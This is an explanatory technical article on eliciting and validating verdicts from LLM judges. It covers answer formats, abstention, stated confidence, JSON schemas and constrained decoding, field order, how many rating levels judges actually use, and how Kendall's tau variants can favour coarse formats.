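# Eliciting and validating verdicts from LLM judges: forced answers, abstention and stated confidence

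## What an LLM judge is asked for, and the forms its verdict can take

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually written by another model. A person or a program gives it the text and instructions, and it returns a label, a score or a preference as its verdict on that one item. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" for this practice. The practice spread because human experts are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE handle free-form answers badly, since they mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference.

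*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM judging as a model applied to an input and a context, which is mostly the prompt. Because both model and prompt shape the result, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) counts each pairing of model and prompt as a separate judge. By that count, changing the answer format in the prompt creates a new judge, even if the model stays the same.

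### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts become benchmark scores. Of the 49 healthcare studies covered in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used judges for evaluation and benchmarking, nine used a judge to give feedback to agents in a multi-agent system, and three used a judge's ratings in training. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a good answer should meet. Five judges grade every response, criterion by criterion where there is a rubric, and the published ability scores are based on more than a million of these judgments.

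In training, a verdict serves as a reward or preference label from which another model learns. The format that suits training can differ from the one that suits measurement. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer-grained ratings often improved training outcomes without consistently making the judgments more accurate.

Judges also filter data before anyone trains or tests on it. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write claims about the contents of 80 databases, then put yes-or-no questions about each claim to three judges from other companies. They discarded any claim that received even one bad mark from one judge, which removed about 14% of the claims. The finished benchmark is a fact-checking task in which a model must label each claim as entailed by the database, contradicted by it, or impossible to decide from the information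 in it.

Safety evaluations also rely on judges to decide whether a response is harmful or whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, bases every headline result on the majority vote of three judges. All three agreed on only about 22% of responses, and each pair agreed on between 36% and 53%. One judge had only 4 billion parameters, and stronger judges might agree more often. But with agreement this low, three different judges could plausibly have produced different headline results.

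### Rating one text and comparing two

In pointwise judging, the judge rates one text. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) adds listwise judging, in which the judge ranks or scores several texts at once.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise judging matters where someone needs an absolute grade, as in rubric-based marking or feedback to students. A preference between two essays does not show whether either deserves to pass. However, Gu and colleagues report that models and people agree more closely when both compare texts than when both assign scores.

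*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) treats the number of texts shown to the judge and the form of its answer as separate choices. For example, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a prompt that shows the judge two answers together and asks it to rate each from 1 to 9. Subtracting one rating from the other gives the preference, and equal ratings produce a tie even though the prompt never mentions ties.

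### One item in seven formats

In an invented example, a user asks who designed the Harrow Bridge and when it opened. The judge has a source stating that Ada Lindqvist designed the bridge and that it opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1934. Answer A reads "Ada Lindqvist designed it, and it opened in 1934." Answer B reads "It opened in 1931." Answer A covers both parts of the question but gives a debatable date, while answer B gives the more natural date but leaves out the designer. The last column of the table shows invented but plausible verdicts on these answers.

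| Format | Question to the judge | Allowed answers | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | Does the source support answer A? | yes, no | yes |
| Yes or no with "undecided" | Does the source support answer A? | yes, no, undecided | undecided |
| Short rating | How good is answer A? | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Long score | How good is answer A? | 0 to 100 | 62 |
| Comparison without ties | Which answer is better? | A, B | A |
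| Comparison with ties | Which answer is better? | A, B, tie | tie |
| Verdict with confidence | Does the source support answer A, and how likely is your verdict to be right? | yes or no, plus 0% to 100% | yes, 55% |

Verdicts that take a side, such as "yes", "no", "A" and "B", are called directional, and allowed labels that take no side, such as "undecided" and "tie", are called undecided verdicts. A format with no way to decline, tie or answer "undecided" is a forced choice. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as a forced choice, a mapping from an instruction and two responses to one of the two. The sample comparison prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a third code for a tie. Gu and colleagues describe a four-option version that separates "both good" from "both bad".

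A judge given a forced choice must pick an answer even when it is unsure. Theologitis and colleagues told their filtering judges to answer "no" if unsure whether a claim's label was correct, because they preferred losing good claims to keeping bad ones. This is sensible for a filter, but a "no" can then mean either "this label is wrong" or "I can't tell", so the share of "no" answers would be a poor estimate of how many labels were wrong. Without such an instruction, the person reading the results doesn't know which answer the judge gives when unsure.

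Rating formats have a similar problem. A 3 out of 5 for answer A could mean that the answer is mediocre, or that the judge defaulted to the middle because it had no good grounds for a 2 or a 4. People also have trouble rating this item, and one careful rater might find both a 2 and a 4 reasonable, which is called rating indeterminacy.

### A schema for a verdict

When a program reads the verdicts, free text is awkward. Biskupski and Kleber asked 37 models for a simple structured answer through the prompt alone, and dropped seven of them, mostly very small ones, largely because too few of their responses contained valid output. Developers now usually supply a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that an output may contain. The usual notation is JSON, a plain-text format for named fields. A schema for the bridge item could look like this:

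```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "A short explanation of the verdict"
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["supported", "refuted", "undecided"]
    },
    "confidence": {
      "type": "number",
      "description": "Probability from 0 to 1 that the verdict is right"
    }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "verdict", "confidence"],
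  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" line lists the only verdicts the judge may return. Deleting "undecided" from it forces the judge to choose, even if the instructions stay the same. The "required" line means the judge must return a confidence number every time, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to one. Providers enforce such a schema by constrained decoding, which sets to zero the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema.

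Some details depend on the provider. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, requires every field to appear in the "required" list and accepts a minimum and maximum for numbers. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* doesn't allow numerical limits, so the sample gives the confidence field's range only in its description, and the program that reads the output has to check that the value is in range. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead. Both providers return fields in schema order if all are required, so here the explanation comes before the verdict.

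A valid output may still be a guess. As Theologitis and colleagues point out, a judge guaranteed to return one of three labels would score about 33% on a balanced test even if it picked at random. A schema also doesn't guarantee a verdict, because both providers let a safety refusal override it. This matters most for judges that read harmful text. Biskupski and Kleber had to leave out three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked some of the test material. Such a refusal is a missing verdict, and counting it as "undecided" would mix items the judge never assessed with items it found unclear.

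### Three kinds of hedging

People use "hedging" to mean an undecided label, a qualifying phrase or a confidence number. On the bridge item, the judge could return "undecided". It could return "supported" and write in the reasoning field that the date is arguably right, since cars first crossed in 1934. Or it could return "supported" with a confidence of 0.55. A program can count the label and set a threshold on the number, but the phrase usually sits in a text field that no program reads, so a heavily qualified "supported" is counted the same as a plain one. The schema doesn't keep the three consistent, so a judge can write "hard to say" next to a confidence of 0.95.

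The label and the confidence score also convey different information. One claim in CLAIMDB is that most families in a small Californian town choose homeschooling, but the database behind it holds no information on homeschooling. The correct label is "not enough information", and a judge could properly return it with a confidence of 0.99. Here the undecided label describes the evidence, while in other uses it means that the judge could not work out the answer. A schema with a single "undecided" value merges these meanings unless the instructions specify which one is intended.

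Scores and confidences should be kept separate for a similar reason. A score measures how good the text is, while a confidence estimates how likely the verdict is to be right. A judge can be nearly certain that a terrible answer deserves 1 out of 5. Patel and colleagues ask for both. For problems with a single right answer, their schema has an explanation, a grade of CORRECT or INCORRECT, and a confidence from 0 to 1. For rubric criteria, a score from 0 to 1 replaces the grade. They then multiply each criterion's score by its confidence and average the products. A criterion fully met (score 1.0) at confidence 0.6 therefore adds as much as a criterion 60% met at full confidence. Low confidence reduces the credit for a criterion that the judge thinks the response met, but changes nothing for one scored at zero. In the rubric prompt, they also tell the judge to return 0.0 when it lacks the information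 to decide, so "cannot tell" and "not met at all" get the same score.

The confidence in these examples is stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes in its output. Coverage, calibration and discrimination describe the performance of a judge that can state confidence or choose an undecided option. Coverage is the share of items on which the judge gives a directional verdict. A forced choice makes it 100%, apart from refusals. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. A judge that states 70% confidence on every item and is right on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a person choose which verdicts to recheck.

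### Does a format reveal an assessment or help to create it?

Suppose an LLM judge labels answer A as supported by the source, rates it 2 out of 5, and then picks it over answer B. The model may compute a single assessment of answer A, with each format reporting a different part of it. A better format would then report more of that assessment. Or each format may trigger a somewhat different computation, with no single assessment behind the three verdicts, in which case the choice of format partly determines the verdict.

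There is evidence that a judge's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) contain information about which answer is better that its verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the activations, matched them 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy requires no judgment of quality, since always picking the shorter answer gets 79.9% on this set. With length and eight other surface features controlled for, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels.

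This partly supports the first explanation. However, the probe learned from human labels, and Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that the judge may not have used the information a probe can decode. The advantage also disappeared on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. They also found that in comparisons, editing the activations a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers was enough to flip the verdict, whereas in rubric scoring of a single answer the decision formed in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The texts and questions differed along with the format, so this doesn't show that the format caused the difference.

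According to Mukherjee and Sitaram's summary, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced a shared "latent evaluator" in the middle-to-late layers of several judges that feeds fragile output branches specific to each format. This would explain why one model gives different scores under different formats. If this finding holds up, both explanations are partly right, because the formats draw on a common assessment but the last steps toward a particular format can still change the verdict.

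## How a schema changes what the judge writes

A schema can affect a judge in two ways. The model usually sees the field names, labels and descriptions along with the prompt, which changes the request it reads. Constrained decoding then blocks some of the tokens the model could otherwise choose as it writes. Developers tend to turn on both together, and much of the argument over whether schemas make models worse is about which one is responsible.

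### Masking and renormalising

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A program then either samples a token according to those probabilities or picks the most probable one. Constrained decoding adds two operations before this choice. The software sets the probability of every token the schema doesn't allow next to zero (masking), then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising). The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

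Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write one step of this as:

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid x, R, s_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, R is any reasoning the model has already written, and s_{<t} is the part of the answer written so far. V_C is the set of tokens that the constraint C allows next. The indicator **1** equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. If Z_t is close to 1, the model would very likely have produced an allowed token anyway, so the mask barely changes the probabilities.

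Suppose a judge is checking answer A about the Harrow Bridge and has reached the verdict field. The answer names the right designer and gives a debatable date, so the judge gives "mixed" the highest probability, but the schema allows only "supported" and "refuted". For simplicity, assume each label is a single token.

| Label | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
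| supported | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| refuted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| mixed | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two surviving labels sum to Z = 0.50, so dividing by Z doubles them to 0.60 and 0.40. A program that picks the most probable label now returns "supported" instead of "mixed". The output would be the same if the model had started with 0.60 and 0.40 and assigned "mixed" zero. Unless the program logs the probabilities from before the mask, a reader can't tell that half of the probability was on a label the schema had ruled out.

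Labels that span several tokens can produce stranger results. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that masking is myopic, because it blocks tokens that would immediately break the format without checking where the allowed ones lead. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "supported", 0.10 to "not supported" and 0.50 to "not enough evidence", and the schema allows only the first two. At the first token, "not" has a probability of 0.60 and is allowed because "not supported" begins with it. After "not", the mask leaves only "supported". The judge therefore returns "not supported" with probability 0.60, which is the model's 0.10 for that label plus the 0.50 it gave to "not enough evidence".

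Renormalising over whole labels would give 0.80 for "supported" and 0.20 for "not supported". Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to produce this result, but sampling from the exact distribution is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. A simpler precaution for a judge with a few fixed labels is to choose labels that begin with different tokens. If "refuted" replaced "not supported" and kept its probability of 0.10, the mask would remove "not enough evidence" at the first token, and renormalising would give 0.80 and 0.20.

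### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected output format stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The proof is short. Write Y* for the correct answer and multiply the formula above over all T of its tokens:

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

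Each Z on the correct answer's path is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers that answer's probability. Similarly, when the program always picks the most probable token, removing other tokens doesn't change its choice if the correct token was already the most probable.

Nguyen and colleagues use "soundness" to mean that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. A schema that omits the correct label is therefore unsound. In the bridge example, masking raises the chance of a right verdict from 0.30 to 0.60 if "supported" is correct, but lowers it from 0.50 to zero if "mixed" is correct. If 100 items have these same probabilities, and 30 are supported, 20 refuted and 50 mixed, a judge that always returns the most probable label gets 50 right without the mask and 30 with it. A later section covers how such errors affect people's conclusions.

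Soundness depends on the kind of constraint. Format constraints enforce only syntax, such as JSON brackets, while validity constraints also rule out impossible answers. Validity constraints gave Nguyen and colleagues the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. In one of their tasks, the model joins the last letters of four names, and the validity constraint requires exactly four letters. This constraint is safe because the task guarantees a four-letter answer. A list of allowed verdicts is also a validity constraint, but a fact-checking task doesn't guarantee that every claim is either supported or refuted. A developer who leaves out a third label is assuming that every claim in the data is one or the other.

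The proof also requires the reasoning to be fixed. If the reasoning sits in a field of the same JSON object, the mask applies while the model writes it and may change it. The proof gives no general answer for this case, because the constraint may remove good reasoning, bad reasoning or some of each. When Nguyen and colleagues held the reasoning fixed and constrained only the final answer, accuracy on the last-letter task rose by about three to six points for all six models in the comparison. These were small open models, and they were solving puzzles rather than acting as judges.

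### The cost of asking for a format

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the dispute over schemas by reporting that models became less accurate when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that the restrictions tended to hurt open-ended reasoning but left classification the same or better. dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied in 2024 with *Say What You Mean*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the reply attributed the drop to unfair comparisons between constrained and unconstrained settings. If the two settings use different prompts, the loss could come from the prompt, the decoding constraint or both.

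*The Format Tax* separates these losses. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles. They also tested some of the models on writing. Six were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were closed models accessed through an API. The models answered in free text or in one of four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX). The "format tax" is performance in free text minus performance in the required format. To isolate the effect of constrained decoding, the researchers ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without it.

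On the reasoning tasks, the format request alone lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for masking. Lee and colleagues found statistically significant losses in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the loss was already present before masking. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the models got no more answers right.

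Two differences between the studies probably explain why masking lowered scores by 1.6 points despite the proof. In Lee and colleagues' single-pass runs, the model reasoned inside the required format, so the mask could alter the reasoning. They also tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format. Under the stricter rule, masking raises the score whenever it keeps a correct answer readable. Recovering malformed answers removes most of that gain.

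Merely asking for JSON can make a model worse at mathematics, which Lee and colleagues link to changes in answer length. In roughly 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured answer was shorter 71% of the time, and the median change across all pairs was a reduction of 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction, and least often where it stayed about the same. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a format request cuts short or redirects the model's working.

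It also fits the results of two remedies. In the first, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. In the second, the model thinks in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the structured output. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. For writing, the two-call method recovered part of the lost quality, while thinking did not reliably help. The required formats already had a reasoning section before the answer, so a reasoning field inside the schema was not enough to prevent the loss.

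Without masking, three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) gained an average of 1.2 to 2.5 points, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. But when Lee and colleagues turned masking on for formats other than JSON, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics in XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It did not have this problem in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON.

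These results come from problem-solving and writing tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how much a required format worsens a judge's performance. A judge checking a proof has to do some mathematics, and a format request could plausibly cut that work short, especially in a smaller open model. Deciding whether a reply is rude is closer to classification, where Tam and colleagues saw little harm. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models as judges under many designs, but all the judges answered in JSON, so the results can't show how much the format worsened their performance.

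### What enforcement does for a judge

The clearest measured benefit of a schema for judges is fewer missing verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber asked their 37 models for four output formats through the prompt alone. Most models above about 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no other text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets. Many of these models are now old, but a newer one failed in a different way.

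*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers with its thinking budget set to the minimum. About 24% of its free-text verdicts were unreadable because the model fell into long, repetitive text and reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. An enforced schema, which still put the explanation before the verdict, reduced these failures to about zero. Ayyagari expects that a normal thinking budget would also have fixed most of them, so 24% is not a typical rate.

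The schema did not make the verdicts repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers ten times at temperature zero, which is supposed to pick the most probable token every time. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a pair of runs still disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. Where the verdict changed at all across the ten runs, a pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

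Valid output can also be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from documents into JSON. The models followed the schemas almost perfectly, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values right on text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. The benchmark tested extraction rather than judging, and it counted only exact matches as right.

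### Why the order of the fields matters

A model can use only the text that comes before the token it is writing, so the verdict can depend on the written reasoning only if the reasoning field comes first. If the verdict field comes first, the model commits to "supported" or "refuted" before explaining it, and the explanation can then only justify that choice. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that putting the conclusion first eliminated the benefit of a reasoning template on a problem-solving task.

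Judges show the effect too. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had models score 25 sets of dialogues in JSON. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) gave a mean score of 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, even though the reasons were similar. Another model's score barely changed, from 7.54 with the reasons first to 7.69 with the score first. The study didn't test which order was more accurate, and the models are old. But a two-point shift means that scores collected under different orders shouldn't be averaged together.

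*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give their decision without an explanation. Most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B deteriorated sharply, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, were as stable as before or slightly better.

Adding a reasoning field can help even a model that already thinks before answering. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to classify short workplace messages by the order of their argument, for example conclusion first and then reason. Requiring a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five model set-ups that had room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking mode on throughout, rose from 82% to 99%. This is consistent with *The Format Tax*, because Lin compared schemas with and without a reasoning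 field, while Lee and colleagues compared reasoning inside a schema with reasoning in free text. Free reasoning before the structured answer may help more than a reasoning field does.

A judge's explanation should normally come before its verdict, as in the sample schema. The explanation may still be a rationalisation. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) in which models' answers were often fixed before they wrote out their reasoning. Putting the reasoning first also changes the verdict's token probabilities, which matters if they are used to measure confidence.

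### Instructions inside the schema

Developers often treat the field descriptions in a schema as documentation. Lin tested whether these descriptions also work as instructions to the model. The test set had 48 messages in four categories with meaningless names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model needed the definitions to classify them. Lin moved the same definitions between the prompt and the schema, ran each condition five times, and tested ten set-ups of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

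Most models did about equally well with the definitions in either place. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were 11 to 13 points worse when the definitions were only in the schema. Lin then put correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped the definitions among the categories in the schema. The table shows accuracy for models with thinking off.

| Model | Correct definitions in the prompt only | Conflicting definitions in the schema |
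|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so at 7.1% Claude Haiku 4.5 was mostly following the wrong definitions. The schema's influence on GPT-5.5 is harder for developers to detect, because the model scored 100% with the definitions in either place and the influence showed only when the definitions conflicted. Turning on thinking barely helped GPT-5.5 (75.8%).

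This test used classification with a single output field and very few items, and Lin found no reliable placement effect in some further tests with several fields. The conflict was also as severe as possible. A judge's schema is more likely to go out of date gradually. For example, someone might change the prompt so that "supported" requires every part of an answer to match the source, but leave an old description in the schema saying that the main point is enough. Different judges could then apply different standards to the same item. Generating the prompt wording and the schema description from a single definition avoids this.

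### Do schemas make judges less biased?

Patel and colleagues state that structured output reduces their judges' verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and position bias (a preference for the answer in a particular place). They cite earlier work for this and don't test it. Their judges grade one response at a time, so they couldn't show a preference for the first or second of two answers.

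Judges that return JSON can be biased. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie and asked for a JSON verdict of A, B or tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference. Scores for preferring Markdown to plain text with the same content ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and scores for preferring longer answers to shorter ones ranged from −0.12 to 0.44. Position bias was at most 0.04.

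Only the two Gemini judges had JSON enforced. They had the highest formatting bias of the five, 0.76 and 0.72, and both preferred longer answers. The other three wrote free text from which a program extracted the JSON, and their position bias was just as small, so enforcement probably doesn't explain the low position bias. A proper test would run the same judge with and without a schema, which Soumik didn't do.

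*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) did compare a JSON schema with free text, but for approve-or-deny decisions instead of judging. It tested whether an emotional story changed the decisions of eight models. The story shifted outcomes by −0.5% with the schema and −0.8% in free text, neither distinguishable from zero. The schema made no visible difference, but there was almost no bias in either condition for it to reduce.

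Typed decision models restrict the output even further, since they return a probability for each allowed option and generate no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on eight such models and found each model biased in three to eight of the tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but the swap hardly affected the LLM judges from 2026, which wrote a short explanation before the verdict. The two groups also differ in training, so the explanation may not be the reason for this difference, but the results don't suggest that a narrower output makes a judge fairer.

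## How many grades a rating scale really gives

A judge with 101 possible scores may use only a few of them. A scale's nominal levels are the scores it allows: two for yes or no, five for a rating from 1 to 5, and 101 for a whole number from 0 to 100. The number of levels a judge effectively uses depends on how evenly it spreads its scores. If most answers get the same score, a program can't use the scores to tell those answers apart, however long the scale is.

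### Counting the levels a judge uses

Counting the different scores in a judge's output gives a poor measure, because a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. A better measure starts from ties. If p_i is the share of items that receive score i, the probability that two randomly drawn items have the same score is the sum of the squared shares. The effective number of levels is one divided by that probability:

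$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose a judge rates essays from 1 to 5 and gives 50% of them a 4, 30% a 3 and 20% a 5. The tie probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the scale has 1/0.38, or about 2.6, effective levels. If the judge had used all five scores equally often, the tie probability would have been 0.20 and the scale would have had five effective levels. The same calculation works for stated confidence.

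*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare five formats. Its 4,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assessed the same 15,406 answers in every format, with reasoning turned off.

Three of the formats rate one answer at a time: accept or reject, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. In the other two, the judge compares two answers and gives one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In the anchored format, the judge compares each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt. In the tournament, the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt once, and each answer's score is its average estimated chance of winning. The table gives the range across the three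 judges.

| Format | Nominal levels | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Anchored comparison | 5 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament | varies | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

A related measure, based on Shannon entropy and less affected by the most common scores, gives 9.1 to 12.4 levels for the 0 to 100 scale. Across the two measures, the scale is equivalent to roughly 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two to three times as many as the 1 to 5 scale, although the 0 to 100 scale has about 20 times as many nominal levels.

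The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of their ratings were multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's ratings. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had already found a similar pattern, with peaks at 60, 70, 80 and 90 in 64,000 ratings on a 1 to 100 scale.

The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability, and the judge for 0.4%. This is partly arithmetic, because any two-level format must tie at least half of all random pairs. All the judges graded the same pool of answers, and a different pool could give a very different result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to six benchmarks from 0 to 5, and it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. At least 62% of random pairs must then tie, so the scale had at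 most 1.6 effective levels, fewer than the two levels of an evenly split yes-or-no format. How finely a scale separates items depends on the items, so it has to be measured on the ones being graded.

### What ties do to a selection

Ties are most harmful when a program must pick one answer. When the judge could only accept or reject, about three-quarters of prompts had several answers tied for the top score, so a program that kept the top-scoring answer was choosing among them at random. Comparing the tied answers directly can break the tie, but it can also introduce errors.

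Gondara and colleagues checked how often the selected answer was also GPT-4's top-rated one. For DeepSeek, this happened on 50.5% of prompts with an accept-or-reject scale, 58.2% with a 1 to 5 scale, and 60.7% with a 0 to 100 scale. Random selection would have matched on 35.7%. These figures measure agreement with another model, and people might have preferred different answers.

The researchers then tested whether the format affected the models trained on the selected answers. For each of the five formats, they used DeepSeek's scores to keep the best answer to each prompt, and from those kept the top 10%, 25% or 50%. They added two baselines, random selection and selection by length. They fine-tuned 66 copies of Qwen3-4B, three for each combination of selection method and percentage and three on the full pool. For each of 300 new prompts, four other judges compared each model's answer with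 a strong reference answer.

At the 50% setting, selecting data with a judge beat random selection for the 1 to 5, 0 to 100 and anchored formats, according to all four judges, by about 4 to 11 percentage points in win rate. But no format beat another according to more than one judge. The formats also selected quite different data. At the 10% setting, two formats' selections shared, on average, only 2% of their combined examples.

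The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points, so it doesn't show that the formats are equally good. A small disadvantage for accept or reject remains plausible, since it did worse than 1 to 5 in all 12 combinations of judge and selection rate. These are not 12 independent tests, however, because the same trained models appear under each judge.

### Why tau-b can favour a coarse format

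Researchers often compare a judge's ranking with a reference ranking using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It looks at every pair of items. A pair is concordant if the judge and the reference put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, two common versions are:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(\text{pairs the reference orders})(\text{pairs the judge orders})}}$$

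Tau-a and tau-b differ only if there are ties. Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers that the reference ranks a, then b, then c. A judge accepts a and b and rejects c. This ties a with b and puts both above c, so two of the three pairs are concordant. Tau-a is 2/3, or about 0.67. Tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82, because one of the terms in its denominator excludes the tied pair.

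A program that uses these verdicts to pick the best answer must break the tie between a and b by chance, so it will pick answer a only half the time. Its final ranking has a tau of 1 if it puts a first and 1/3 if it puts b first. The average is 2/3, which equals tau-a. Tau-b is higher because it adjusts for the tie, and this favors the coarse format.

This reversed the order of the three rating formats for DeepSeek:

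| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.384 |

Tau-a has a different weakness when a tie is the right answer. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied automatic metrics of translation quality and found that up to 53% of the pairs they examined had equal human scores. In their example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which swaps only the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks the four translations that people scored equally. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics (0.78 and 0.77), but tau-a is higher for the second (0.47 and 0.60).

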